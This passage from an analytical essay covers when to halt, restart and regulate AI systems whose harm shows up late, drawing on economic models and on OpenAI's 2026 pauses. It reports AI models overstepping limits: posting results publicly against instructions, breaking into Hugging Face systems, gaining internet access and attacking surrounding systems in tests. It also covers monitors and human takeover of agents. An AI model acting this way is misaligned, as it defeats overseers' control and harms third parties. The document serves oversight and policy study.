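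The legacy depends on when past steps happened as well as on their size. Suppose two steps each had a 0.1 probability of crossing the threshold. The legacy is 0.03 if both happened a year ago, 0.11 if one happened a year ago and the other last month, and 0.17 if both happened last month. While the stock stays at or below its previous maximum, the legacy shrinks at the rate λπ(1 − π), which has the same form as the rate at which optimism grows in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

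The best policy depends on three target levels for the stock, *Q*. Let *m* be the net gain from adding slightly to the stock, leaving catastrophes aside. Let *D* be the damage from a catastrophe at the current level, *D*′ the extra damage from one more unit of stock, *h* the chance that one more unit triggers a catastrophe if none has been triggered before, and *r* the discount rate.

| Target | What the planner knows | Condition |
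|---|---|---|
| *Q*ᴺ | No catastrophe is possible | *m* = 0 |
| *Q*ᴰ | A catastrophe is on its way | *m* = *D*′ × λ/(λ + *r*) |
| *Q*ᴱ | Nothing has triggered a catastrophe so far | *m* = *hD* × λ/(λ + *r*) |

The factor λ/(λ + *r*) discounts damage for the delay. With a discount rate of 4 per cent a year, it is 0.98 for a mean delay of six months and 0.56 for one of 20 years. A long delay therefore reduces the discounted damage from experimenting with higher levels, even before the legacy is taken into account.

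Some earlier economists assumed that a catastrophe was coming and asked how to prepare for it, which leads to *Q*ᴰ. Others assumed that crossing the threshold has an immediate effect, so a planner who has seen no catastrophe knows that past levels were safe. With a delay, the planner's situation usually lies between these two cases, and what the planner should do depends on which of *Q*ᴱ and *Q*ᴰ is larger.

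The first theorem covers the case where *Q*ᴱ is below *Q*ᴰ, both are below *Q*ᴺ, and the stock starts below *Q*ᴱ. The best policy never reduces the stock. It lets the stock grow to a level between *Q*ᴱ and *Q*ᴰ and then holds it there. If growth stops at a definite date, the final level satisfies

*m* = [(1 − π)*hD* + π*D*′] × λ/(λ + *r*).

Further growth could trigger a catastrophe if nothing has yet, and it would worsen the coming damage if something already has. The bracket compares these two risks. In this case the second risk is smaller, so a larger legacy at the time of stopping goes with a higher final level. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. If the catastrophe is probably coming anyway and cutting back would reduce the damage only a little, the planner should take the benefits while they last.

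The second theorem applies when *Q*ᴰ is below *Q*ᴱ. If the legacy is large enough, the best policy first cuts the stock to limit the damage from a catastrophe that may be on its way. As time passes without one, the legacy shrinks and the planner lets the stock grow again. If the stock's past maximum was above *Q*ᴱ, the stock eventually returns to that maximum but never exceeds it. Otherwise it approaches *Q*ᴱ. A larger legacy makes the early cut deeper but does not change where the stock ends up. The theorem requires the best path to stay below *Q*ᴺ and below any level that would certainly trigger a catastrophe.

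Which theorem applies depends on whether *D*′ is larger than *hD* at the level *Q*ᴰ, meaning that one more unit of stock raises the damage by a larger percentage than the chance *h* that that unit triggers the catastrophe. If *D*′ is larger, the planner should be ready to cut back.

Suppose a hospital group could use one AI system in up to 20 departments, and a catastrophic failure becomes inevitable at some unknown number of departments, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20. If the damage is proportional to the number of departments using the system when it fails, the second theorem applies when *Q*ᴰ is below ten departments. If the failure also does a fixed amount of damage, equal to the damage from ten departments, the limit drops to five, because cutting back then prevents a smaller share of the total damage.

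### From pandemics and carbon to AI

In Liski and Salanié's model of a pandemic, the stock is the number of infected people and the catastrophe is a breakdown of the health system. Which theorem applies depends on how the breakdown's economic cost compares with the deaths it adds. In a simulation that prioritizes the economy, the targets are 50 infections for *Q*ᴱ, 110 for *Q*ᴰ and 300 for *Q*ᴺ. Infections start at 32, and the planner lets them rise to between 50 and 110, and further if the legacy is larger. In a simulation that prioritizes saving lives, infections start at 230. With any positive legacy, the planner then imposes a complete lockdown and, if no catastrophe occurs, lets infections gradually return to 230.

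A simplified climate model gives an explicit rule for cutting back. Suppose each unit of use brings a benefit of 1 and adds 4 to the damage if a catastrophe occurs, discounting is slight, and past use has exceeded *Q*ᴱ. The planner should hold use steady if the legacy is below about 0.25. If the legacy is above that, the planner should cut use as fast as possible, then restore it to the old level.

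All these numbers are illustrative. Liski and Salanié also suggest that different beliefs about the legacy could explain why Sweden imposed milder restrictions than Finland and Norway during the Covid-19 pandemic. Nobody measured those beliefs, so the comparison shows how the theory could apply but does not test it.

The theory applies to AI only if the stock can trigger a catastrophe by growing too large and people can reduce it again. The stock could be the number of departments that depend on a tool, or the amount of access AI agents have to a company's systems. Mitigation would mean reducing the stock after the trigger but before the catastrophe, for instance by withdrawing the agents' access or bringing back manual procedures, and this would have to lessen the damage. Published model weights don't fit because the developer cannot reduce the number of copies.

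The argument for fatalism assumes that the catastrophe happens only once, so that someone who has already triggered it cannot trigger another. In the running example, however, each month of use causes its own harm. Evidence that past use was harmful then means that next month's use would be harmful too, which is a reason to stop. A developer who wants to continue because the damage is probably done should therefore have to show that further use would cause no separate harm and that cutting back would not reduce the coming harm.

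The model also assumes that cutting back cannot postpone the catastrophe and that the planner gets no warning before it happens. An AI developer may have proxy indicators, which would let it revise the legacy sooner.

### Taking control back

A halt can be partial. A hospital can let an AI system choose treatments for some patients and hand the others back to a doctor. Computer scientists call this learning to defer. The early methods were myopic because they decided each case separately, based on its immediate result.

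Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, first published in 2021, compare handing over now with handing over one step later. Both calculations allow for later handovers. The system defers if

P(value of deferring now − *c* > value of deferring later) > τ,

where *c* is the cost of the doctor's time and τ is a threshold that the hospital chooses. The probability reflects uncertainty about how patients will respond, which the method estimates from records of past treatment.

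In an artificial test with 15 steps, the AI's early choices made a bad state more likely later. When deferring carried no penalty, a myopic version of the method deferred only after the bad state occurred, too late to avoid it. The table gives the average value of the outcomes (higher is better), and the myopic column shows this version after tuning.

| Test | AI alone | Expert alone | Myopic deferral | Forward-looking deferral |
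|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | −1.80 | 5.49 | 5.58 | 8.03 |
| Diabetes simulator | 13.20 | 34.24 | 36.82 | 36.93 |
| HIV, first case | 5.84 | 14.12 | 9.67 | 14.79 |
| HIV, second case | 3.29 | 5.63 | 4.59 | 8.75 |

Myopic deferral did almost as well as forward-looking deferral in the diabetes simulator because the effects of treatment appear quickly there. In HIV treatment, where the virus slowly adapts to the drugs, it did worse than leaving every decision to the expert. This fits the earlier finding that a one-step rule works when today's choice has little effect on later ones. The HIV results come from past records rather than a trial of the method, so they depend on how well the estimated model predicts the effects of treatments that patients didn't receive.

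Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, also ask when to give control back. They study AI agents that work on a project over many steps, where one error can lead to others. For example, a coding agent that misreads a test result may edit the wrong file and then draw another wrong conclusion from the outcome. In a simple version with one type of error, the rate of new errors at time *t* is

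μ + (1 − *e*) Σ *a*e^(−β(*t* − *t*ₖ)).

The base rate of errors is μ. Each past error, at time *t*ₖ, initially raises the rate by *a*, and the increase fades at speed β. Human checking, with effort *e* between 0 and 1, weakens the effect of past errors on the rate of new ones.

Records of real agents give some support to the idea that errors cluster. In 950 test runs with 9,017 decisions, 270 of them failures, a model that used the history of errors predicted failures slightly better than one that did not. It also did better on 78 coding sessions with 52 errors. Yan and colleagues call these analyses exploratory, and the error labels for the coding sessions are provisional. They also assume, rather than measure, the effect of human checking.

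They then trained a policy in simulation to decide when to switch control. It handed control to a person after errors and returned it more readily after a period without them. When the tendency of errors to trigger further errors was half its baseline strength and the AI started in charge, the person was in control for 0.9 per cent of the time. This rose to 46.4 per cent at the baseline and 73.6 per cent at one and a half times the baseline. Raising the cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 times its baseline cut the share from 76.0 to 13.7 per cent. With higher switching fees, whoever started in charge kept control for longer, so organisations that find it costly to switch should expect to be slower both to hand control to a person and to return it to the AI.

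The policy relies on detecting errors as soon as they happen, and Yan and colleagues leave detection delays to future work. This assumption matters a great deal when harm appears late. If the extra risk after an error halved every month but the error took six months to surface, less than 2 per cent of that extra risk would remain by the time a person took over. A period with no detected errors would also be misleading, because recent errors might not have surfaced yet. For slow harms, regular human control on a fixed schedule could be safer than waiting for a warning. Yan and colleagues also expect that delays may make sustained supervision more valuable.

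### Why a pause alone fixes nothing

Some automated systems respond to harm with a temporary penalty, which makes them avoid similar actions and fades once harm stops appearing. Hiremath (2026), in *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization*, developed a test for whether the harm then comes back. The tester lets a stimulus, such as harmful content on a recommendation platform, spread for a while and then removes it. After a wait, the tester restores the original visible conditions and introduces the same stimulus again, keeping the AI's rules frozen and resetting its memory.

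Hiremath proves that if the AI and the platform both behave as before, the second round has the same probabilities as the first. The harm can shrink only if the AI acts differently or its surroundings have changed. This is close to a truism, but people can easily overlook it when they decide to restart after a quiet pause, even though the quiet may show only that nobody was using the system.

Hiremath's remedy is to keep a lasting record of where harm occurred. Whenever harm in an area passes a threshold, the platform adds to that area's record and makes it harder for content to reach the area. If the record for harmful areas exceeds that for other areas by *g*, the odds of content entering the harmful areas at each step fall by at least a factor of e^(−*wg*), where *w* is the strength of the restriction. With *w* = 2 and *g* = 0.5, for example, a 20 per cent chance falls to about 8 per cent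 or less.

In simulated networks of 250 users, harm appeared 50 steps after the exposure that caused it. With the lasting record, the peak spread in the second round was 0.33 times that in the first, compared with 0.98 when the AI had access to the record but the platform did not act on it. The system kept 82 per cent of its task performance. Switching off the restriction for only the second round raised the ratio to 0.91. A record that slowly faded gave a ratio of 0.38, nearly as low as the permanent one, and would suit systems that later improve.

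The evidence comes only from simulation, and the method requires knowing which exposure caused the harm. If the platform attributes the harm to the wrong area, the mistake stays in the permanent record. People can also blame the wrong thing, as players did in Parakh and Feigh's naval game.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI halted and restarted work on its most advanced models several times in 2026. In most cases the unwanted behaviour was visible soon after it happened, so these episodes are better evidence about rules for restarting than about harm that appears late.

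The first pause involved a model that can work on its own for long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused access after staff using the model in a limited internal release saw unwanted behaviour that its evaluations had not covered. In one case, the model published its results in a public code repository despite instructions to post them only on an internal channel.

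Before restoring access, OpenAI made four changes. It built new evaluations from the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can pause a session, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious breach in the several weeks since.

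The main criticism is that OpenAI published no standard for restarting beforehand. It did not say how many situations it had replayed, what share of unwanted actions the safeguards caught or what result would have kept the model paused. Critics also called the company's general rule circular, because it requires a halt until safeguards meet a "Critical standard" that the company has not defined publicly. The replay was a sensible test of whether the same failures would recur, but it provides little evidence about new kinds of failure because the situations came from the same period of use that had guided the repairs. The quiet weeks are also weak evidence. If serious breaches happened once every ten weeks on average, four weeks would still pass without one about two times in three.

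The day after publishing this account, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cyber abilities. The safeguards for normal use had been switched off because of the test's purpose. OpenAI later said that, based on follow-up tests, those safeguards would have prevented the incident. Safeguards that justify a restart in one setting therefore do not protect a setting where they are switched off.

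This incident led to a second, broader halt. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access on its research computers, then decided for each type of work whether it could resume. It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

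In August, OpenAI also halted some work before seeing any harm from it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. The company paused all internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The visible-harm rule would have given it no reason to pause.

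The company also changed its rule for individual alarms. If the monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models use.

The large run restarted on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, an older model without its usual safeguards tried to attack surrounding systems in 56 per cent of cases, while Astra never did. OpenAI continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

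About a month later, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model had gained limited internet access in September. Having the new requirements "in place" was therefore not enough. That condition covered work OpenAI had completed but set no limit on how likely another failure could be.

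On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had resumed both reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. This time the company kept training offline. 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that training will stay offline until OpenAI considers its safeguards sufficient. Cutting internet access makes the restart less dependent on the model behaving well. OpenAI is again relying on its own judgement to decide when to reconnect, and it has published no threshold.

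Anthropic took a different position at first. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its control over them, but withdrew that promise in February. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic said a pause would be unnecessary if developers followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. By early September it had also paused some training, and Fortune (2026) found its explanation similar to OpenAI's. Both companies traced the behaviour partly to their models' training environments. If they are right, tighter security limits the damage, but part of the cause remains until training changes too.

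### Criteria for halting

An organisation can set these criteria before it first uses a system.

1. Halt when the probability of harm exceeds the limit for full use, which is 0.05 in the running example. The organisation does not need proof. Suppose it thinks that a system is harmful with probability 0.02, and an alarm goes off that would do so with probability 0.8 if the system were harmful and 0.1 if it were safe. The probability rises to 0.14, which is enough to halt while someone investigates.
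2. Add the cost of halting. If a one-month halt costs 3 because staff have to return to manual work, it is worthwhile only above a probability of 0.2. Keeping manual procedures in practice lowers this cost and makes it easier to halt early.
3. Set a deadline for dismissing an alarm, after which use stops automatically. OpenAI's 30 minutes suits an agent that can do damage within hours. A hospital tool may allow a few days.
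4. Limit the harm that could be in the pipeline. Six months of full use could leave harm of 120 still to come. An organisation that cannot accept more than 60 has to run the system at half scale until the first results arrive.
5. State what a halt covers, including tests and internal use, and who may order it. A regulator may also be able to order a withdrawal.

### Criteria for restarting

If the organisation halted on a suspicion, a period in which no harm appears can be enough to justify a restart. That period should start from the last use and be at least as long as the longest plausible delay before harm appears. If harm was confirmed, the organisation has to make a repair before restarting and judge how likely the repair is to work.

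Suppose that the running example's system has proved harmful and a repaired version is ready for month 10, with 15 months left. If the repair has failed, the system is as harmful as before, and results again take six months. With a probability *x* that the repair works, one month's trial followed by a pause is worth

1 − 20(1 − *x*) + 9*x* = 29*x* − 19.

The organisation should keep the system halted if *x* is below about 0.66 and resume full use at once if *x* is above 0.95. Between those values, it should run the trial and wait. The wait can be much longer if the delay is random. For example, if a repair has a 30 per cent chance of having failed, the probability of harm falls below 0.05 only after a one-month trial is followed by more than a year with no harm appearing.

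To estimate *x*, the organisation should test the repaired system on the situations that led to the harm and on new ones not used in making the repair. It should decide before the test which result would keep the system halted, and publish that criterion if outsiders bear part of the risk. If the same kind of failure happens again after a restart, the organisation should lower its estimate of *x* for the next repair, because the last estimate was probably too optimistic.

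## Dividing the decision between developers and regulators

In the running example, one decision-maker counts all the harm, whoever suffers it. An AI developer usually bears only part of the harm, so it may act as if it were short-sighted, no matter how well it plans ahead.

Suppose the developer receives the whole monthly benefit of 1 but bears only a share *s* of the harm. Before any result arrives, a month of use is worth 1 − 0.2 × 20*s* = 1 − 4*s* to the developer, which is positive if *s* is below 0.25. Once harm has appeared, another month is worth 1 − 20*s*, which is positive if *s* is below 0.05. A developer that bears between 5 and 25 per cent of the harm therefore uses the system throughout the blind period and stops when harm appears. This matches the visible-harm rule and leaves society 15 worse off than a one-month trial followed by a pause. A developer that bears less than 5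 per cent never stops, and society's expected total falls to −72.

This developer already knows what to expect, so better forecasts would not change its behaviour. Its behaviour will change only if someone else changes what it pays or what it is allowed to do.

Competition makes the problem worse. A developer that pays for half of the harm would choose the trial if it had no rivals, because the trial is worth 13.4 to it and continuous use is worth 8.4. But if pausing for five months creates more than about a 35 per cent chance of losing the later market to a competitor, continuous use becomes its better choice.

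### A race with late results

*Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) models a race in which investors arrive one after another, and each decides once how much to put into a technology that may not work at all. If it works, each unit invested succeeds at a rate λ, but a success becomes visible only after a lag Δ. The first success wins a prize of 1 and ends the race.

An investor therefore has two worries. The technology may be impossible, or an earlier investor may already have won without anyone knowing it yet. If *p* is the current probability that the technology works and *K* is the amount that others have invested during the last Δ, investing is worthwhile when

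*p*e^(−λ*K*) > (α/λ)e^(*r*Δ),

where α is the cost per unit and *r* the discount rate. The left side is the probability that the technology works and that no success is already in the pipeline.

Without a lag, everyone invests fully until *p* falls to the threshold on the right, then stops for good. With a long lag, investment alternates with breaks. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the lag is 1, the threshold is 0.29 and *p* starts at 0.4. By the model's formulas, everyone invests fully for about half of the lag. Nobody invests for the other half, because it has become too likely that an earlier attempt succeeded and the success isn't visible yet. When the first attempts prove to have failed, investment resumes at 40 per cent of its original level, and the cycle repeats with less investment each time. If *p* starts above 0.58, there are no breaks and investment only declines.

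A single funding agency would invest the same total amount but spread it differently over time. It can wait for the results of earlier attempts before paying for more, while each investor in the race has only one chance. The race therefore leads to too much early investment. Breaks in investment also occur when investors are unsure how long the lag is, if it is long enough. If investors can choose when to invest and the lag is long, they invest in bursts, one lag apart.

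Investors take these breaks because a rival may have won, and the model does not include harm. A pause in an AI race is therefore weak evidence that developers have become more careful. AI developers may find out quickly whether a product sells but slowly whether it harms anyone. Under the model, they would then have no reason to pause, because only a delay in learning about success produces the breaks.

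### Approval, withdrawal and liability

A regulator can approve a product before release, order its withdrawal afterwards, or make the developer pay for harm. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) compares these instruments in a model with two phases of learning. Before release, a firm pays for tests. After release, evidence arrives at no direct cost and possibly at a different speed, but a bad product does harm in the meantime. Everyone sees the same evidence and shares the same belief *q*, the probability that the product is good.

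Under the best policy for society, the firm abandons the product if *q* falls to *s*\*, releases it if *q* rises to *S*\*, and withdraws it after release if *q* falls to *z*\*. The withdrawal threshold *z*\* lies between the other two. Keeping a product on the market can be worthwhile at a belief too low for release, because use provides free information. Below *z*\*, more testing of an unreleased product may still be worthwhile because tests do no harm in the model.

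A firm that earns the same whether its product is good or bad would skip the tests, release the product at once and never withdraw it. Full liability corrects this if the firm also receives all of the product's benefits. If some of the benefits go to others, full liability makes the firm too reluctant to release. In the running example, a developer that pays for all the harm but receives only a share *b* of the benefit values the one-month trial at 15.4*b* − 4. If *b* were below 0.26, it would refuse the trial, even though the trial is worth 11.4 to society.

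Henry and colleagues therefore find that liability should cover less than the full harm when a good product benefits others. Lowering the firm's liability to match its share of the benefits would lead it to withdraw the product at the right time. But even at the best level of liability, the firm pays the whole cost of testing, so it gives up too early on doubtful products and releases promising ones too soon.

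A withdrawal order can enforce the same threshold *z*\* without charging the firm for earlier harm. The product is then worth more to the firm than under liability, so the firm tests for longer before giving up. If the evidence at release is well above the withdrawal threshold, the firm also releases earlier.

Under authorisation, the regulator controls both release and withdrawal, and the firm decides only how long to keep testing. A firm that receives nearly all the benefits and pays for none of the harm keeps testing bad products for too long, in the hope of a lucky result. Liability makes such products less attractive to the firm. If most of the benefits go to others, the firm tests too little, so the regulator should drop liability and set more lenient standards for release and withdrawal. Henry and colleagues cite Covid-19 vaccines as an example, since several governments promised manufacturers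 legal indemnity.

The model assumes that evidence starts to arrive as soon as the product is on the market, but no evidence arrives during a blind period. The table shows what each instrument achieves in the running example if the developer receives all the benefit and, without the instrument, would pay for none of the harm.

| Instrument | Expected total for society |
|---|---|
| None | −72 |
| Withdrawal at the first sign of harm | −3.6 |
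| Approval of one month's use, then a compulsory pause | 11.4 |
| Full liability | 11.4 |

Withdrawing the AI prevents most of the damage but comes too late to make deployment worthwhile. Liability works even though the harm appears late, because the developer expects to pay for it and so chooses the trial on its own.

The effect of liability, however, depends on whether the developer can pay. Suppose a regulator withdraws the system when harm appears and the developer can pay at most *A* in total, where *A* is between 20 and 120. Using the system during the five months of waiting earns the developer 5 for certain and raises its expected payments by 0.2 × (*A* − 20), so it prefers to keep using the system if *A* is below 45. Victims must also be able to show that the system caused the harm, which is difficult for emotional dependence or loss of skill. For slow harms, a condition imposed before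 release is therefore more reliable than either later remedy.

### When a regulator should not reopen a decision

A regulator that approves a system can usually change its mind later. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023) study when a regulator should give up that power. In their model, a regulator first allows or blocks an activity whose effect on welfare is uncertain. The effect becomes known only if a firm goes ahead. The regulator can then order the firm to undo the activity, which costs the firm *k*.

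If the firm would go ahead anyway, the regulator should block the activity in advance only if its expected effect is negative and *k* is above a certain limit. When a doubtful activity is easy to undo, it can be right to allow it in order to learn about it.

The running example fits this model if the regulator can only allow or block full use. At a probability of harm of 0.1, full use followed by a review before month 7 is worth 10.2 − 0.1*k*, so the regulator should block the system if the cost of withdrawal, *k*, is more than 102. If harm took 12 months to appear, the value would be −1.2 − 0.1*k*, and the regulator should block the system even if withdrawal were free. Ottaviani and Wickelgren prove more generally that the case for blocking in advance is stronger when less time remains to use the information.

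The threat of a review can also deter a developer from deploying a worthwhile system. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.02, the developer earns 0.1 a month, and withdrawal would cost it 150. The developer expects to earn 2.36 but to lose 0.02 × 150 = 3 from withdrawal, so it never deploys. If the regulator promised not to reopen the decision, the developer would deploy, and society would gain 14.4 on average.

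Such a promise leaves a harmful system in use for the full two years. If the regulator could pay for the withdrawal out of public funds, the developer would deploy and society would gain 21.24 − 3 = 18.24. The model has no such payments, so for AI the promise is better as a last resort. Ottaviani and Wickelgren also find that a regulator can sometimes solve the problem by committing to a more lenient standard for later review.

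A firm may deliberately make its activity harder to undo. Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest that Facebook's integration of WhatsApp, which it bought in 2014, made a later break-up more expensive. AI can become harder to withdraw without any such intention, as when clinicians lose their manual skills. By the time a regulator reviews the system after a year, withdrawing it may be too expensive, even if the regulator still has the legal power to act.

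### Who should look for harm

In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) study who should investigate a new product for harm. A firm divides its resources between developing the product and looking for harm. If it spends a share *p* on the search, it has probability *p* of discovering how harmful the product is, and the result becomes public. But the search takes resources from development, which makes success less likely. The regulator can investigate only after the product reaches the market.

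The party that can investigate more easily should do most of the investigating. Aircraft development needs scarce capital and talent, while methods for assessing harm are well established, so the regulator should investigate. For digital platforms, Figueroa and colleagues assign the main responsibility to firms, because regulators find the harms hard to assess and firms can spare the resources.

The regulator in the model can fine the firm once it has proof of harm, spend a budget on investigations, and try to ban a product without proof. The law can limit each of these powers. The regulator cares more about consumers than about profits, which makes it too cautious. The right limits correct this bias and lead it to act efficiently after release.

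The same limits remove the firm's reason to look for harm. When the expected harm is small or moderate, an efficient regulator allows a product whose harm is unknown, so investigating could only produce evidence for a fine. When the expected harm is large, the regulator bans the product unless someone establishes how harmful it is, in which case it sets the fine at its maximum. The firm could avoid the ban by investigating, but the fine would take all its profit. In both cases, the firm does better to spend everything on development.

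To get the firm to investigate, the law has to make the regulator's later decisions less efficient. When the expected harm is small, the law could still allow bans without proof, so that a firm that doesn't investigate risks a ban. When the expected harm is large, it could limit fines, so that a firm that reports harm keeps some profit.

Competition makes each firm investigate less, because searching for harm slows it down in the race for the market, but several firms are searching and any of them may find the harm. Together they can investigate more than a monopolist would if luck largely determines which firm wins. Figueroa and colleagues also mention a case that fits the model's trade-off but does not test it: OpenAI disbanded a long-term risk team after promising it 20 per cent of the company's computing resources and not delivering them.

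For simplicity, the model sets profits and harm to zero while the regulator investigates. This leaves out the main drawback of investigating late, which is that harm builds up in the meantime. A long blind period therefore strengthens the case for making developers investigate before release, even if a regulator could do it more cheaply later.

### An adaptive speed limit

A regulator can limit how fast use grows instead of choosing between approval and withdrawal. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by doing with learning by waiting. In the model, a firm chooses the level of a technology in each period, and the level can never fall. The technology is either good or bad for society. The firm gains and loses when society does, but it gives more weight to gains relative to losses than society does. It may also know more than the regulator, who does not know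 what the firm knows or how strong its bias is.

The regulator first works out the deployment path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. It then uses this path as an upper limit on the firm's deployment. The limit is adaptive because the path depends on what the regulator learns over time.

A version of the running example shows how this works. Suppose that the regulator can allow use at a tenth of full scale, that this is as informative as full use, and that nobody can reduce use once it has begun. The best limit is then a tenth for the first six months. If the first result is good, the regulator lifts the limit, and otherwise it keeps the limit at a tenth for the remaining 18 months. The expected total is

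0.8 × (0.6 + 18) − 0.2 × 24 × 1.9 = 5.76,

compared with −72 for immediate full use.

By the first theorem, no other system of taxes, subsidies and limits gives society a better worst-case outcome, whatever the firm knows and however strong its bias. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator does not, the regulator can do no better than steer the technology itself, so no rule can guarantee more than the regulator would achieve that way. A better-informed firm may choose to stay below the limit. Because the firm cares less about losses than society does, society would also want it to hold back whenever it chooses to. The firm's private information can therefore only improve on the guarantee.

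The second theorem concerns time consistency, which means that the regulator never has a reason to replace the rule later. Some other rules match the speed limit's guarantee but are not time-consistent. For example, a regulator could add payments that reward the firm for moving closer to the limit, but it would later do better by abolishing them, since the firm would then be freer to stop early. If the technology has a finite number of levels, the plain speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that gives the best guarantee.

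Both theorems assume that the level cannot fall. This fits published model weights, and perhaps tools that organisations come to depend on, but not a system that the developer can switch off while waiting, for which the one-month trial yields 11.4. The limit must also be one that the firm cannot exceed at any price. For AI, a regulator would have to measure the level, for instance by number of users or computing power, and be able to enforce the limit.

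The theory allows for harm that may become visible only after enough time at a sufficient scale, but Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be and who should set it. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments now looks premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm. The lack of significant harm so far is good evidence about harms that appear quickly, but much weaker evidence about harms that take years to appear.

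### Successors who start from scratch

Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator remembers what it has learned, but a new minister or chief executive may not. *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) examines what happens when successive decision-makers ignore the evidence from earlier years.

As in Liski and Salanié's model, a catastrophe becomes possible once a stock of past actions has passed an unknown tipping point. The tipping point is either at zero, so the danger exists from the start, or at a known higher level. Nobody observes whether the stock has passed the tipping point until the stock reaches that higher level. Each year without a catastrophe suggests that the danger has not begun and that there is still something to protect.

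A new decision-maker who ignores the evidence from a year without harm is too pessimistic. For example, if that year has lowered the probability that the danger already exists from 0.2 to 0.03, the newcomer starts again from 0.2. In this model, pessimism leads to more use, because further use does not increase the danger once the stock has passed the tipping point. This is a form of the fatalism that Liski and Salanié describe.

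Guillouet and Martimort show that a cap on the first actions improves welfare if decision-makers start out more pessimistic than society should be and the higher tipping point is either close or very far away. If decision-makers start out too optimistic, a minimum level of action may be better. The proof covers only a cap that lasts a very short time, so it does not establish how long a real one should last.

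In *Acting in the Darkness* (2026), Guillouet and Martimort show that a planner could avoid the problem by committing in advance to a rule that sets the action for each level of the stock. If everyone follows the rule, the planner can infer from the stock how much time has passed and therefore what to believe. Successors would have to follow the rule, but they would not need to remember the evidence.

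The argument for a cap does not apply to systems like the one in the running example, where each month of use does its own harm and a pessimist would use the system less. The problem of memory still applies, because a new manager who doesn't know when use began or which results are outstanding cannot tell whether a quiet period is reassuring. Guillouet and Martimort expect institutions that preserve this knowledge, such as independent agencies with long horizons, to have less need for blunt caps.

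### Promising both safety and speed

A regulator may want to promise the public a limit on risk and developers a limit on delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether the regulator can keep both promises when nobody knows how productive safety research is. The risk it considers is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

In Gan's model, an AI lab divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and safety research. More capable models are more dangerous, but safety knowledge reduces the danger of every later model. The numbers are based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the lab needs 18 months to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The probability of catastrophe during that period is 75 per cent. The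 regulator promises that the risk will never exceed about 5 per cent a month and that no milestone will arrive more than 12 months late.

Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger 5.8 times. If the lab devotes all its computing power to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the productivity fitted to the group's judgements, and the total is about 17.2 months. The deadline allows 18 + 12 = 30 months. If productivity is below 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

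Gan also finds a policy that keeps both if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. The lab spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then follows its original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it needs only an eighth of it to match the original pace and can spend the rest on safety. At a productivity of 0.69, this lowers the probability of catastrophe to 8 per cent. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' services, including all of the value from the first two years. Gan does not establish whether any policy keeps both when productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69.

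A regulator that cannot rule out low productivity in safety research has to accept uncertainty about either the dates or the risk. Under a risk ceiling, development is delayed longer when safety research is less productive, by 25 months at half the fitted productivity and by 52 at a quarter. Fixed shares of computing power keep the dates predictable but leave the risk uncertain. If safety research achieved nothing, one such rule would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab would spend more time with dangerous models.

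These figures follow from the AI Futures Project's judgements and are not estimates. The model also assumes that the regulator can measure the current risk, which is hardest when harm appears late. Outside assessors would have to use forecasts to enforce the ceiling, whereas they can check a limit on computing power or on use immediately. In practice, a regulator should not promise both limits before it has evidence about how well safety research works.

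### What current law requires

In the United States, state laws on the most advanced models rely mainly on disclosure, and neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. According to a California Senate press release, it creates no new liability for harm, although the state can fine developers that break its rules. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to IRMI, the state attorney general will enforce it, and private parties will have no right to sue under it.

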